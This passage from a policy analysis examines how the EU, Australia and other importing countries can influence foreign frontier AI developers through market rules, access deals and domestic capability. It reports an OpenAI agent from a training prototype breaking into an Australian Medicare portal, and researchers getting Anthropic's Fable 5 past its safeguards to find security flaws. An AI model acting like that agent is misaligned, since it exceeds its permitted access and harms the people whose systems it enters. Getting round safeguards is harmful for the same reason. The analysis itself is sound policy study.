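Training and internal deployment are harder for the EU to regulate because they already mostly take place elsewhere. The GPAI rules apply to developers that put a model on the EU market. If a company in San Francisco keeps a model for its own research, the Commission has little authority over it, even though signatories to the Code commit to considering the risks of using a model as well as selling it.

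Leicht thinks politics matters as much as these economic conditions. In his account, rules that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies work best when few politicians are watching. Officials can then build compliance routines that survive later opposition, as they did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AI no longer escapes political attention, and a developer that finds a European rule too annoying can ask the US administration for help. This is a serious objection to relying on the Commission's powers, although two months of enforcement is too short to show whether he is right.

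### Whether a developer can make a separate European version

The remaining condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that companies can't cheaply vary the product from one market to another. If they can, only Europeans get the safer version.

In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026), Christoph argued that companies can limit their compliance with EU rules to Europe more easily for AI than they could for personal data. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems that store data, process it and record people's consent. They then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for the rest of the world. An AI developer, by contrast, can release the same trained model in every country and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone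 else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model.

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out that big organisations can easily afford separate compliance teams for different jurisdictions, while mid-sized ones struggle to do so.

*Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (Iradukunda, October 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the Code. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures act on the model throughout, not on the products built with it, and that companies that sign the Code will apply them worldwide because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

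The two disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. He adds that EU requirements could influence practice this way only if the EU specifies them early enough. Even Leicht, who opposes using European law to influence American developers, thinks it is infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market. The remaining dispute is over how many of the Code's safeguards have to be built into the model.

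ALLAI gives filtering dangerous material out of the training data as an example of a safeguard under the Code. This has to happen before or during training, so a company that wanted an unfiltered model for other countries would have to pay for a second training run. Iradukunda is right about safeguards like this one. Protecting the model's weights from theft is also hard to do for Europe alone, because someone can use a copy stolen in Texas to cause harm in Europe.

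Training a finished model further so that it refuses certain requests is cheaper. This changes the weights, but a company could keep two versions if it was willing to test and maintain both. A filter that checks users' prompts and the model's answers is even easier to limit to one region, because it is separate from the model and the company can switch it on only for customers in Europe. Evaluations fall in between, because a developer that discovers a danger while testing for the AI Office can use that knowledge everywhere but can still choose to fix the problem only where a regulator asks.

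Anthropic's failure in June to separate foreign users from American ones is only weak evidence that a developer can't divide its market. Nationality is harder to check than location, and the company had to comply quickly. With several months to prepare, it might well have managed a European version.

A developer could add the safeguard everywhere, keep a separate version for Europe, or leave the European market. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving would forfeit €400 million a year in profit, and that the safeguard costs €20 million in the EU and €60 million in the rest of the world, through slower service and lost sales. Adding it everywhere costs €80 million. If a separate version needs its own training run at €300 million, that option costs €320 million, so the developer adds the safeguard everywhere. If a separate version costs only €5 million, that option costs €25 million, so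 the developer protects only Europeans.

The Code leaves much of this choice to the company. A developer that can make a risk acceptable by filtering prompts and answers does not need to change the model. Where filters are easy to get around, the AI Office could insist on safeguards in the model itself, which would make worldwide effects more likely, but it would need good technical evidence to justify that demand.

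It is also hard to tell how much of a company's behaviour the Code has caused. *The EU Code of Practice* equates the Code's safety frameworks with documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predate the Code. If Anthropic tests its models the same way for every country, it may simply be following its own policy. The Code may then matter most when a company wants to weaken its policy, because a signatory would have to defend the change to the AI Office.

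### What a much smaller market can do

A small country faces the same three responses from developers, but its market is worth far less to them. Suppose the developer makes only €10 million there, and the safeguard costs €1 million in that country and €79 million elsewhere. The other invented costs stay the same.

| Who requires what | Safeguard everywhere | Separate version | Leave the market | Developer's cheapest choice |
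|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: filtered training data | €80m | €320m | €400m | Safeguard everywhere |
| EU: filter on answers | €80m | €25m | €400m | Separate version |
| Small country: filtered training data | €80m | €301m | €10m | Leave |
| Small country: filter on answers | €80m | €6m | €10m | Separate version |
| Small country: filtered training data, which the EU already requires | No extra cost | €300m | €10m | Keep the safeguard |

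A small country can't get a model changed on its own and risks losing access to it by trying, but it has a better chance with rules about the product. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that businesses at first resisted a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's consumer agency. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This is one interviewee's account, and a label costs a company very little, but the change is the kind one would expect from the figures.

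The last row of the table suggests another approach. A small country can require what the EU already requires, because the developer has already done the expensive part of complying. But few governments have copied the whole EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. It also found that Peru had passed laws that echo the Act but, according to analysts, lacked the oversight to make them work. Brazil's bill is still in committee after more than three years.

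Countries could instead reuse European test results without copying European law. Christoph proposes a standard summary for every model report, listing which version the developer tested, what access the testers had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra could use it to decide whether the testing was good enough for Australia, without repeating the tests. Countries that want to build their own testing industry may still prefer a national system, even if it costs more.

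This is closer to what Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, calls experimentalist governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and jurisdictions learn from each other. It works only if developers agree to share the reports. Article 55 protects the information that companies give the EU, including trade secrets, so the AI Office can't simply forward it to the Australian government. Australia could make sharing a condition of sale. Small markets could also set such conditions together, as *Treaty-Following AI* suggests middle powers might do for AI agents. They would then need some of the cooperation that supporters of this view hoped to avoid.

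Switzerland has relied on the EU more completely than any other country in Schwab and colleagues' sample. They found only one relevant Swiss instrument, a non-binding one, and an expert reviewer attributed the gap to reliance on the AI Act's reach abroad. Swiss users get any safeguard that developers build into a model for the EU, at no cost to the Swiss government. But developers must report incidents to the EU and its member states, and the Commission can't order a model off the Swiss market. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its effect on the EU market, so a danger that mainly affected Switzerland might not count as systemic.

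## The case for resilience, access and domestic capability first

Leicht argues that importing countries should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies build their models, whether by treaty or by rules like the AI Act. He wants them to spend their money and political capital at home, on defences against misuse and on preparing for economic disruption. Other writers who doubt that importing countries can control foreign developers care more about securing access to foreign models or building domestic ones. A country could pursue any of these programmes without the others.

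### Why outside control might fail

Leicht has few objections to the text of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, and calls the Code of Practice's safety chapter a very effective tool. But he doubts that the Commission could enforce the rules against an American developer backed by the US administration, because European governments would fear retaliation. He expects even less from treaties, since the UN has no real power over an issue if a major power objects.

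He thinks the political inattention that helped the GDPR take hold abroad will not return. Opposition has come earlier with each new attempt, and he does not think a Democratic president would welcome European regulation of American AI companies either.

He also thinks these attempts do damage. In the United States, people who worry about catastrophic risk now face accusations that they want to import European regulation. In importing countries, they look willing to use up the nation's bargaining power on a global mission. He accuses them of hesitating to support European data centres and models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

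By contrast, Leicht thinks work at home is both useful and feasible. He expects criminals to see people in rich importing countries as good targets, and those countries' governments are slow to prepare. In his view, the EU can't control the models, so a worried EU would have to fund defences that also benefit other countries. The economic danger is also greater for importing countries, because a government that hosts AI companies can tax them and redistribute the money. Leicht contrasts today's growth gaps of about 3% with possible gaps of 10% or more. If two economies start out equal and one grows three percentage points a year faster, it will be about a third larger after ten years. With a ten-point gap, it will be about two and a half times as large.

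Britain's experience gives some support to the claim about retaliation. According to Merchant, the United States made its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, a framework for technology cooperation, conditional on unrelated trade issues and then suspended it. ECFR adds that Washington used its technological dominance to demand regulatory concessions. But a country that drops its AI rules may still lose a deal over an unrelated trade dispute.

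The claim about reputation is weaker because Leicht cites no polls or votes to support it. He also writes that most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of a recent call for "red lines" at the UN, so it is hard to see how that campaign could have put them off.

He is more convincing when he argues that the safety movement has few skilled people, so anyone who works on a treaty is not working on defences. This matters less for a government. Australia, for example, can set conditions for model providers and pay hospitals to update their software in the same year. Its main constraint may be how much goodwill it has in Washington, so for governments the argument depends mostly on how likely the US is to retaliate.

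### Defences at home

Cybersecurity shows most clearly what resilience would involve. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security holes, to about 50 organisations. They used it to scan their own software and by June had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking the findings, telling the software's maintainers, and fixing the flaws.

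An importing government can help with much of that slow part without asking the US government. It can pay engineers to check and repair widely used open-source software, and it can require power companies and hospitals to install repairs quickly. Each repair to that software protects everyone who installs it, in any country.

Leicht does not estimate what resilience would cost. For comparison, Australia is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand the cyber capabilities of its signals intelligence agency, according to Merchant. The ten-year total is about 130 times the yearly budget of Australia's AI safety institute. Leicht thinks rearmament in Europe and East Asia gives governments an opportunity to fund resilience work, but they would have to find the money every year.

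Relying on defences may also cost an importing country more than having the developer remove the danger, because thousands of hospitals and power companies may have to protect themselves against a capability that one company could have kept out of its model. Leicht would reply that the country can't make the company keep it out.

Defenders also need good models. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A government that can't use such a model before then will find fewer software flaws in time to fix them. Leicht accepts this in *Import Imperatives*, arguing that a country with weaker AI than its attackers has an unacceptable security deficit. His plan for domestic resilience therefore depends partly on access to foreign models.

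### Managed dependence

In a study published by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant thinks Australia can't build a frontier model and will depend on the United States for one. She proposes "managed dependence", which means making good terms of access an explicit goal instead of accepting whatever the market and the alliance provide. Australia would seek access to the same models that Americans can use at home, and reliable computing in Australia for sensitive work.

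This would take three sets of negotiations. The US government would sign a technology deal that was not tied to other disputes and exempted Australia from export controls on frontier models. Merchant sees a precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, under which the US government certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own. The developers would promise prompt releases and fair prices for Australian customers, which goes beyond anything in Australia's memorandum with Anthropic or Britain's with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Cloud companies would guarantee computing capacity in return for land, energy and planning approval.

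The United States would need a reason to agree. Merchant looks for Australian supplies that are critical to AI, hard to replace and scarce, and she admits that none yet gives Australia enough leverage. China produces 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, and a second Australian refinery could make Australia a main supplier outside China. American companies can more easily place data centres elsewhere. They have disclosed plans to invest about US$16.5 billion in Australia, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. Merchant hopes that Australia can stand out by hosting the training of frontier models, since connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia already takes four to seven years.

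She rejects threats to withhold any of this, because Australia's value to Washington rests on trust. The US State Department launched a similar arrangement for a group of friendly countries, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. A place in the supply chain may help a country in negotiations, but it doesn't guarantee access to a model.

Managed dependence costs less than building a frontier model, but it limits what a government can do. Merchant would confine the Australian AI Safety Institute to national security tests that the United States values. That would leave the institute little time to examine problems such as a model that gives Australian patients bad advice.

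Leicht also favours import deals, which he thinks should cover three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, and a country can guard against this by making it easy to switch suppliers. Computing power may run short, and suppliers may serve their home customers first, so the country should buy from data centres in several places. The exporting country may also cut off access altogether. Leicht calls this a nuclear option, because it would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He accepts that no importing country can fully protect itself against it.

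### Who lost access to Mythos and Fable

Between April and July 2026, foreign users had trouble getting or keeping access to three Anthropic models. The company made some of the decisions behind this, and the government made others.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who took it | Result for foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 partners | Anthropic | Very few have access |
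| 2 June | About 150 more organisations may join | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Organisations in more than 15 countries gain access |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and Mythos 5 goes to a few partners | Anthropic | The public can use Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Foreign persons need a US licence for both models | US Commerce Department | Everyone loses both, as Anthropic shuts them off |
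| 26 June | Certain "trusted partners" can use Mythos 5 again | US Commerce Department | Only foreign staff of those partners and of Anthropic benefit |
| 30 June | The licence requirement ends | US Commerce Department | Fable 5 returns on 1 July, but talks on Mythos 5 continue |

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because hackers might use it. The government may then have slowed its spread. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed extending access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

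Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June. Capital Brief reported that the Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, said they came from countries including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also gained access. CPO Magazine reports that Europeans had worried for weeks about being left behind. The new partners started about eight weeks after the first group, and attackers with a similar model could have used that time.

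Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5 has fewer so that trusted partners can use it for defence. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it. It covered organisations incorporated outside the United States and foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States.

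Americans lost access to the two models only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. Its other models stayed available, so customers in Melbourne lost the best model but could still use an older one.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find security flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless.

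Access returned in stages. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. But on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so the government had a say in their access even without a formal order. An update on 1 July said that access to both models had been restored, but did not specify whether this included those partners.

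### What an access deal is worth

The halt supports Merchant's concern about access. One department imposed it without consulting other agencies, and the head of its export control bureau told Congress that no interagency review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Departments that manage relations with allies may have had no formal chance to object. The halt also casts doubt on Leicht's view that cutting off access is a nuclear option. Washington cut off access in one afternoon over a fairly narrow technical dispute, and Anthropic resumed business within three weeks.

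American law did little to protect foreign users quickly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation behind the order concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. The order nevertheless applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown notes that the department had for years treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

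The halt also shows that an arrangement with one country can offer little protection when that country's government changes its policy. Britain had close ties with Washington and a memorandum with Anthropic, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British users lost the model on the same day as everyone else. A developer can't promise access that its own government forbids. The exemption from export controls that Merchant wants is meant to address this problem, and Washington would at least have to single Australia out to cut off its access. But the US government could withdraw the exemption too, just as it suspended Britain's technology deal.

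Merchant's other aim, for Australians to have the same models as Americans, would not have helped either. For the first two weeks of the halt, neither Australian nor American customers had access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Buying from several American developers gives only limited protection against actions by the US government, which has authority over all of them. On 26 June, OpenAI released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

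Still, the government gave a security reason for the halt and ended it once Anthropic had changed the safeguards, which is different from cutting off an ally to win a trade dispute. But American customers also lost access, which gave them and Anthropic a reason to push for its return. If developers learn to check nationality quickly, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few Americans would have reason to object.

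### Building capability, alone or together

The surest protection against a cut-off would be a good model that no foreign government can switch off. ECFR proposes that the EU start a club of middle powers to develop one. Members would fund joint research into cheaper ways of building AI, perhaps in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They would also share computing power. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "gigafactories", supercomputing sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips, and other members could use these in return for payment and access to their own computers. The club would also offer the results to poorer countries, which often have to choose between American and Chinese products.

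The cost of catching up is very uncertain. Merchant cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for developing frontier AI, roughly twenty times the gigafactory budget. That figure presumably covers far more than training one model, since a single large training run should cost somewhat more than a billion dollars by 2027. The club could probably afford to train one big model, but paying for later ones would be harder without the income that American companies earn from their customers.

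The Economist expects a state-backed attempt to catch up to fail, and Leicht gives several reasons why it might. The most ambitious projects outside the United States and China aim for the computing power that America had a year ago, while American companies keep building. A cheaper method would not solve this, because the search for new methods also benefits from scale and large developers can adopt whatever works. It could also take years for failure to become obvious. A government that has put hundreds of millions into a national project will be tempted to wait another year or to make its own offices use what it built. Leicht complains that French civil servants already start meetings on a domestic video service that doesn't work and then switch to the phone.

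Merchant makes a related argument against a plan to spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" in Australia. Merchant argues that importing frontier models is cheaper while Australia can get them, and that a domestic model would be too far behind to replace them if it can't. This is probably right for defence against the most capable attackers, but it is less convincing for a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes, because a model from last year can do that reasonably well.

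Leicht himself sees a use for a weaker model as a fallback, and suggests that European allies could share Mistral for this purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 100 a year from frontier models and would gain 70 a year from a fallback that costs 5 a year to keep ready. In an 18-day halt, the country would lose about 5 without the fallback and 1.5 with it, so the fallback would save 3.5, less than its annual cost. In a six-month halt, it would lose 50 without the fallback and 15 with it, a saving of 35. The fallback is then worth having if the annual chance of a six-month halt is more than one in seven. If five countries share the cost equally, that threshold falls to one in thirty-five.

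A government could secure a fallback without a domestic developer by downloading an open-weight model and running it on computers it controls. No one could then withdraw that copy, but Merchant and Leicht both warn that open-weight models trail the frontier and that developers may stop publishing good ones. A domestic developer is insurance against that, though both it and the club would still need American-designed chips.

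### How much of this needs other governments

Resilience requires the least cooperation, because a government can repair its own systems and train its own staff. But it still needs a foreign developer, and sometimes that developer's government, to give it access to the best tools.

Managed dependence relies more on the US government than a treaty among importing countries would. It can also set importing countries against each other. Merchant urges Australia to become a training hub before another country does, and names Canada as the country most comparable to Australia. If both compete for the same data centres, Washington can offer each of them less. Leicht recommends that middle powers negotiate together. This would reduce the problem, but it would require much of the same diplomacy that he finds unpromising when its purpose is safety.

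Several governments would have to fund a shared laboratory for many years and agree on who may use its computers when they are scarce. ECFR thinks such a group should start by developing AI together and leave regulation for later, because most middle powers, including Japan and India, currently care more about innovation than regulation. If that is right, countries that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI could still cooperate on building it.

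Supporters of this view therefore accept a good deal of international cooperation. They object mainly to using it to control how other countries' companies develop AI, though Leicht thinks middle powers might be able to influence development again once they are stronger. Building that strength would take years, but Anthropic expected its competitors to match Mythos by the middle of 2027.

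## How far national law reaches a developer abroad

Most importing countries have some policy on powerful AI models, but few of these policies require anything of the company that builds the model. Schwab and colleagues have mapped the policies in detail, but their study covers only what governments have written down. The best evidence of what a binding rule can achieve therefore comes from older disputes with foreign technology companies.

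### What twenty jurisdictions require

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the statutes, decrees, official guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society, duties to test models or check claims about them, prohibitions together with ways of detecting a breach, and duties to report serious incidents. They coded the texts section by section, noting whom each provision bound and what happened if that party ignored it. They also recorded when a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

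Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Japan and Kenya have provisions in all four areas, but none are binding. South Africa has no relevant provisions.

The gap is widest for testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six are binding and only two reach the company that built the model. These two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law on AI. According to the study's abstract, however, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Under the Korean article, companies must make an effort to have "high-impact" AI certified in advance, a weak duty that may explain the inconsistency. Korea has firmer rules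 on risk management, and it is the only country in the sample that has independently imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI. But the highest administrative fine under its law is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000.

Nine of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents address the provider of a model or AI system. Three of those nine, all in EU law, are binding and in force. When the study closed, no provider had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident to any of the other governments.

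Many of the rules would also be hard to enforce against an unwilling company. Ninety of the 136 testing provisions involve self-assessment, and most name a kind of test without stating what counts as passing it, so a regulator would often have no standard for proving that a developer's testing was inadequate. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in a document from Britain's AI Security Institute.

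The study can't show what effect any of these rules has, because the researchers coded texts and did not observe how companies or authorities behaved. Two of their interviews suggest that legal force is an imperfect guide to a rule's influence. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A Canadian one said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The EU's lead may also partly reflect the study's method, since the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act.

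They also left out court decisions and laws that don't address general-purpose AI specifically. This omits most of governments' experience with unwilling foreign companies, because the authorities involved were usually applying privacy or online-safety law.

### What happened when authorities tried

Clearview AI, a company in New York, built a facial recognition database from photographs collected online, including pictures of Europeans. In 2022 the privacy authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch authority said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would look into holding the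 directors personally liable. Clearview also disputed Britain's jurisdiction to fine it about £7.5 million. In October 2025, more than three years after that fine, an appeal tribunal sided with the British regulator and sent the case back to a lower tribunal.

American law had more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit in Illinois by accepting a permanent nationwide ban on selling most private companies access to its database.

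Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had partial success against X Corp, the American owner of the social network X. In April 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts with video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the posts from users in Australia but refused to delete them worldwide. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order for global removal. The judge thought it unreasonable for Australia to decide what people elsewhere could see, and noted expert evidence that an American court would be highly unlikely to enforce such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June 2024. In a separate dispute, X argued that it did not have to answer the commissioner's questions about child abuse material because she had sent them to Twitter before Twitter merged into X Corp. Australian judges rejected this argument on appeal in July 2025.

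Italy achieved more against OpenAI. At the end of March 2023 its privacy authority ordered the company, which then had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed. The fine can't have caused the changes, because it came well over a year after ChatGPT returned.

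The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the website and download the model's weights. Italy's competition authority demanded only better warnings that the chatbot can produce false information, and it closed its case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed.

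Unlike the earlier cases, a dispute between X and Brazil's Supreme Court depended on the company's staff and money in the country. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after a judge threatened to arrest its local representative. The judge then had internet providers block X throughout Brazil and took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses. X was back online in October, after it named a new representative and paid its fines.

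| Case | What the company had locally | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI in the EU | By its own account, no office or customers | Authorities had nothing to seize or block |
| X in Australia, on the video | Users and advertisers | X accepted a local block, and the court refused a global one |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Users, but no EU office | OpenAI wanted to keep the market |
| DeepSeek in Italy, on privacy | Users, but by its own account no operations | The app stores blocked the app, with partial effect |
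| X in Brazil | Users, bank accounts and a related company | The court could block the service and seize money |

An inequality fits most of these results. A company will probably comply if C < pF + M, where C is the cost of complying, F is the fine, p is the chance that the authority can collect it, and M is the profit the company would lose if the authority shut it out. For Clearview in Europe, p was close to zero, so larger fines made little difference. M was also close to zero, and C was high because the company would have had to delete data that its product relied on.

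C was low for OpenAI in 2023, but the Italian market alone doesn't explain its decision. The company later complained that the €15 million fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, which puts that revenue below €1 million. It probably cared more about the rest of Europe, where other privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order. A small country's order can therefore have more influence than its market alone would give it if larger countries seem likely to follow.

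Frontier developers that sell worldwide are more like OpenAI than Clearview, which supports the case for relying on national law. But Italy got OpenAI to add notices, settings and an age check, not to change what the model could do, and X was willing to hide posts only from Australians. These cases show that a government can often get a developer to make easy changes for users in its own country, but they give little reason to think it could get one to retrain a model.

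### The Commission's new powers

The AI Act is meant to bring about those more expensive changes, but the Commission has only been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI since August 2026. Four months is too short for a disputed decision to get through the European courts, so the early evidence is about the Commission's preparations.

According to Schwab and colleagues, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to support the AI Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, one of five contracts the office put out to tender, each on a different systemic risk. The Commission has also promised to fund a European evaluation capacity by 2027. Independent evaluators who rely on developers' goodwill report that access is inconsistent and that they get days with a model, not weeks. The Commission can demand access, so its evaluators should be able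 to get better access, but it depends on an American organisation for part of its expertise.

The legal basis in the Act is less complete than the length of the Code of Practice suggests. A developer that complied with a harmonised technical standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, but the EU does not yet have such a standard for GPAI models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. The Commission would therefore have to rely on the Act's broad wording in a case against a developer that has not signed the Code. The duty to report serious incidents with GPAI models, for example, sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

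### Three gaps in a market rule

Controlling access to its market gives a government little power over a model that is not on the market. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment among ten gaps in Britain's protection. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June came from a prototype in training, so a law that covered only models on the Australian market would not have applied to it.

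Governments can narrow this gap by attaching duties to the company instead of the model. Australia could require any developer that sells one model there to secure all its models, including those it has not released. This would cover OpenAI, but not a laboratory that does no business in Australia, even if its agent did the same thing. The regulator would also struggle to learn of breaches inside a foreign laboratory unless the company or an employee reported them. The British committee wants better protection for whistleblowers, but British law could do little for an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

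Open-weight models create a different problem, because the developer's cooperation helps much less after release. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A government could require safeguards before release, but a developer in Hangzhou has little reason to obey if it earns nothing in Britain. Users can also often remove the safeguards by training a downloaded model a little further. Action against local companies that host or use the model protects a bank's customers reasonably well, but does nothing to stop a criminal overseas from using it.

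The third gap, the Clearview problem, is that a provider with no assets, staff or paying customers in a country can ignore its fines. Governments can ask app stores, payment companies and internet providers to cut the provider off, and those companies usually have local businesses to protect. Such blocks work better on ordinary users than on people who want the product for a crime, who have the most reason to look for a way around them.

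According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the British committee's proposed regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services. It could use all these powers against a laboratory in London, but against one in California it could only suspend the British service and hope that the threat of suspension would affect training. The committee's report describes most developers of the most advanced models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

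### What enforcement costs in Washington

A government that does have power over American companies may face US retaliation for using it. Canada introduced a digital services tax that fell mostly on large American firms. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada withdrew it. Washington has also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

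Australia has so far resisted American pressure over its technology rules. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report, describes American anger at the ban on social media for under-16s and levies on platforms that carry Australian news. Washington called another plan to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship". Australia has kept the ban and has refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass its copyright law when they train models. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that ministers expect a backlash over AI rules. He thinks that if they do, they have decided that public concern at home favours acting anyway.

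These examples partly support Leicht's warning about retaliation and suggest that the danger varies between countries. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and had a trade agreement at stake, while Australia depends much less on American buyers. But frontier AI may give Washington more leverage than social media did. Australians can manage without a social network, but a hospital or security agency that relies on an American model has more to lose if access ends. The export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly that can happen.

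The companies also want data centres in Australia. OpenAI has joined a plan for a 612-megawatt one in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland. Both projects were still awaiting approval in September. If the companies build them, they will have valuable property that Australian courts can seize, which would raise p in the inequality above. But as Merchant warned, threatening such projects could damage the trust that brought them to Australia.

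### Australia's planned standards

Australia is about to test how much a medium-sized market can demand of developers abroad. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* explains that the country relied mainly on voluntary guidance until July 2026. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards backed by law. The Australian Computer Society's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that these would cover data centres' energy use and payment for creative work, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027.

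The emphasis on frontier safety came after OpenAI disclosed the June breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese with early advice on 12 October. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and it wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

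On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
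- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when standards and rules change.

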